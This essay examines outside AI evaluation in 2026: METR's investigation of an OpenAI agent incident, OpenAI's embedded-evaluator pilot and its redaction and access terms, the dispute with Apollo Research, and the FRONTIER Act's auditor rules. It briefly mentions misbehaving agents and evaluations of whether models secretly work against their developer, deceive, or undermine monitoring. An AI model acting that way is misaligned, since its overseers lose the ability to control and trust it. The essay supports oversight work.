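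The team had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for a total of six days. Both return visits came after the team pointed out gaps. Its first report to OpenAI raised questions about how the company had assembled the data. Its second noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a more comprehensive set. Evaluators who can report what they didn't see have some leverage, because a developer's most convincing response is to show them what was missing.

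OpenAI defined the scope, which covered June 26 to July 13. This was longer than the week mentioned in press coverage, though almost all the transcripts the team read came from that week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The questions were mostly about what the agents did, rather than why staff let a test continue after the June 27 warning.

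METR's standard policy is to take no fee, and it took none here, but it accepted free credits for using AI models through OpenAI's servers. It estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth. The credits went into the investigation and no one profited from them personally, but they mean that OpenAI supplied model access for the investigation as well as the evidence.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but the company could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version and removed some figures. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team changed the structure, emphasis, clarity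 and tone in response.

In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in the future. They say the worry affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without it. This could happen without any threat from OpenAI, and it happened even though no fee was paid.

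The evaluators nevertheless think the exercise set "an excellent precedent." OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and had busy staff answer their questions. Without this access, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved.

The opposing view is that a developer under investigation shouldn't choose the questions or decide what the public may read. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions the August investigation would not have met. Under those conditions, companies could redact only to protect certain critical interests, and only for a limited time. The letter doesn't mention the investigation, and one signatory, Charles Foster, is on METR's policy staff,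 though he signed in a personal capacity. The investigation set a good precedent for letting outsiders in, but its terms would be a poor model for later agreements.

OpenAI invited METR again in November, so METR's report evidently didn't end the relationship. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a harsher report.

### From a promise to a pilot

By September 2026, developers were promising far more than six days. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a commitment by leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged this first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on September 12. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also said that companies shouldn't edit the main findings evaluators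 release, and OpenAI took a similar position a few days later (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

An employee who investigates a flaw can search the company's messages, ask anyone questions and examine models that weren't in the original plan. An outside evaluator with the same freedom could discover that a team had dropped a test, even if nobody had documented the decision. Apollo warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

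On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Their assignments differ considerably:

| Organization | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Specialists working with OpenAI's researchers and using Goodfire's own software |
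| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but in the first phase it examines only that run. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring.

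*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research group Transluce, gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member involved. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

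The evaluators have fairly strong rights to explain what they couldn't do. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain its conditions and limits is essential to the agreement. If a report on long sessions mentioned that the developer had refused access to Vietnamese transcripts, readers would at least know to be suspicious about the system's behavior in Vietnamese.

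### What the evaluators may publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to study these models, which are reportedly the ones that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worry about most. The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a release, so it could still act on a flaw withheld from the public.

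If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, a route similar to the one Cynthia Cooper used at WorldCom. As Transluce describes it, the agreement provides no arbiter outside OpenAI.

Apollo plans two public reports. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This rule is useful, but information can be both confidential and unfavorable, such as a failure rate that would embarrass OpenAI and help a competitor.

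Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip and misunderstandings published, but it seriously hinders anyone investigating tests that nobody ran. If an engineer remembers that a manager cut the Vietnamese sessions from the plan, and nobody wrote that down, her memory is the only evidence.

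### Who may talk to the evaluators

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

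In the payroll case, the contractor and the engineer never opened a ticket, so an evaluator with the complete test database would find nothing about the misdirected email. She might learn of it from a chat message or a conversation with the engineer, but the engineer would have to accept that the company would hear about the conversation first. After the dismissals of October 2026, some of OpenAI's safety staff might well decide not to talk to her.

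OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, and that it had chosen those that mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

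Stan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic also worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. An evaluator who has spent four months with OpenAI's training records knows things that a rival would pay for, even if she never copies a file. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which can keep evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. These address the risk more directly than a list of approved employees evaluators may talk to, which mainly affects what they learn.

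Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, calls the four organizations good picks and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge.

### The dispute with Apollo

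Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training," according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). In November, OpenAI had described access to selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems for the first stage of the work.

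OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. He added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was too narrow to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the group also warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

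The dispute may depend on the meaning of "initial." If OpenAI meant to start with one part of one training run and then widen access, both accounts could be accurate. But Apollo set out to assess four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developer's control during internal use. Data from one part of one model's training provides very little evidence about that claim. OpenAI could resolve the dispute by publishing its schedule for widening access.

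Chen's complaint also shows what an evaluator risks by speaking up. Apollo had secured the right to explain its limits in public, and when it did, a senior executive accused it of trying to apply pressure. He was probably right that public criticism puts pressure on OpenAI, but an evaluator with no legal power to demand documents has few other ways to get them.

### The pilot and the five conditions

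The Evaluator Forum's letter is a useful standard for the pilot because its signatories wrote it before OpenAI announced any terms. It sets five minimum conditions:

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's pilot | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company | Transluce takes no payment, and METR's standard policy is to take none. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. | Partly |
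| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can report disagreements | Four organizations, all working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring | Mostly |
| Public methods and findings, with narrow and temporary redactions, and direct contact with the board | Transluce can reach a board committee, but OpenAI can request broad redactions and bars results on internal models | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | OpenAI decides on further access and later assessments | Little sign of it |
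| The same access as senior staff who do comparable work | Selected models and records, with no access to Slack | No |

Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A refusal would be evidence of independence, but Goodfire could still be sold later. Goodfire may still find many flaws, since OpenAI's researchers want help understanding their models, but the public has less reason to rely on its conclusions.

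The four organizations use different methods but cover a fairly narrow set of subjects. None is assigned to check OpenAI's tests for biological weapons or for harm to vulnerable users. Transluce might find a flaw like the lost prohibition if it happened to read the right transcripts, but nobody is assigned to look for one.

Protection from retaliation matters most for the evaluators' future work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have yet to agree on the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while negotiating the next project with the company it is assessing. The letter proposes funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering, but Transluce already works without OpenAI's money and needs access from the company instead. Only a contract that fixes the next round of access in advance, or a law that requires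 it, would remove the pressure this negotiation creates.

In Gujarat the researchers chose the auditors, but the letter doesn't ask for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluators. A company could satisfy all five conditions and still pick the organizations it expected to be most lenient. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this, since METR had just published an uncomfortable report about OpenAI's agents. But the arrangement wouldn't stop OpenAI or another developer from doing so next time.

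### Anthropic and Google

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a headline from The Next Web, which Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm and conceded in its own announcement that this is not how evaluation should work. The letter's first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but it rules out other significant business between them. A large consulting group may well want to sell services to a leading AI developer, or to sell that developer's products to its clients.

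According to Stan's account of the Reuters report, two people familiar with the talks said that until at least October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. That was weeks after they had promised evaluators the freedom to work as they chose. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The company told Reuters that organizations it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

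Letting a company approve a new evaluator's report gives it more control than anything in the Transluce agreement. This could be reasonable for a few months, because a team that misunderstands a model may publish a false alarm. But a new firm also has the most reason to please its first client.

The companies also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Barring simultaneous work would make leaks less likely, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on its current developer, because it would have no other developers as clients if it lost that one. Evaluators would also lose the chance to try a method that exposed a flaw at one company on the next company's systems.

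Outside evaluators have still produced uncomfortable findings at Anthropic. NPR mentions a November METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The report led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Anthropic had also given METR's David Rein three weeks to attack its internal monitoring, long before the September promises.

Google has made similar promises but shown less progress. The Evaluator Forum's letter lists a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the calls for embedded evaluators, alongside statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. METR's spring study of internal models included Google's. By early December, however, Google did not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators.

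### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

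The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that officials could change later. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire "independent verification organizations," federally licensed private auditors that would continually assess how the developer governs, monitors and reduces its risks. An under secretary at the Department of Commerce would write the rules for licensing and overseeing these auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws.

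The bill's most important change for discovering failures is that a developer could no longer respond to a bad report by ending outside evaluation, because a company that dismissed one verifier would have to hire another. METR had worried that a harsh report would lead companies to stop inviting investigators.

The developer could still hire a more lenient verifier. Suppose its monitoring has a serious weakness, and five licensed verifiers would have a 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30 percent chance of finding it. If an official assigned one of them at random, the chance of finding the weakness would be 66 percent. If the developer chooses the verifier and knows each one's reputation, the chance may be only 30 percent. The strict verifiers then lose clients and can win them back by becoming less strict.

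Strict verifiers don't solve the problem if a developer can hire several and show only the most favorable report. Suppose each verifier has a 70 percent chance of finding a given weakness. A single verifier would miss it 30 percent of the time, but if three examine the developer independently, at least one will miss it about 66 percent of the time, and the developer can submit that one's clean report. Banks that sold mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis could shop among credit rating agencies in much this way. Requiring developers to register every verifier they hire and file every report, including drafts, would prevent such selective reporting.

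The threat of losing a license should discourage verifiers from writing the worst reports, but only if officials can tell a careless report from a careful one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed the regulator's approval, and they still reported that most of the dirty plants were clean. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. If that is true, the government will also struggle to judge the evaluators, unless it hires people who can repeat some of their work.

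Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it needs truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. The history of accounting supports this view. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to catch the false entries that Cooper's internal team later uncovered. In 2002 Congress moved the hiring of auditors from executives to a committee of the board, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act could copy both measures without going as far as random assignment. Records made at the time would especially help with dropped tests, because a verifier can ask about a deletion from a test plan only if the earlier version still exists.

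Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in September that the company supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. A developer that already pays for outside evaluation benefits when the law makes its competitors do the same. It also has an interest in who writes the licensing rules and how demanding they are.

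The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17, so the full House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
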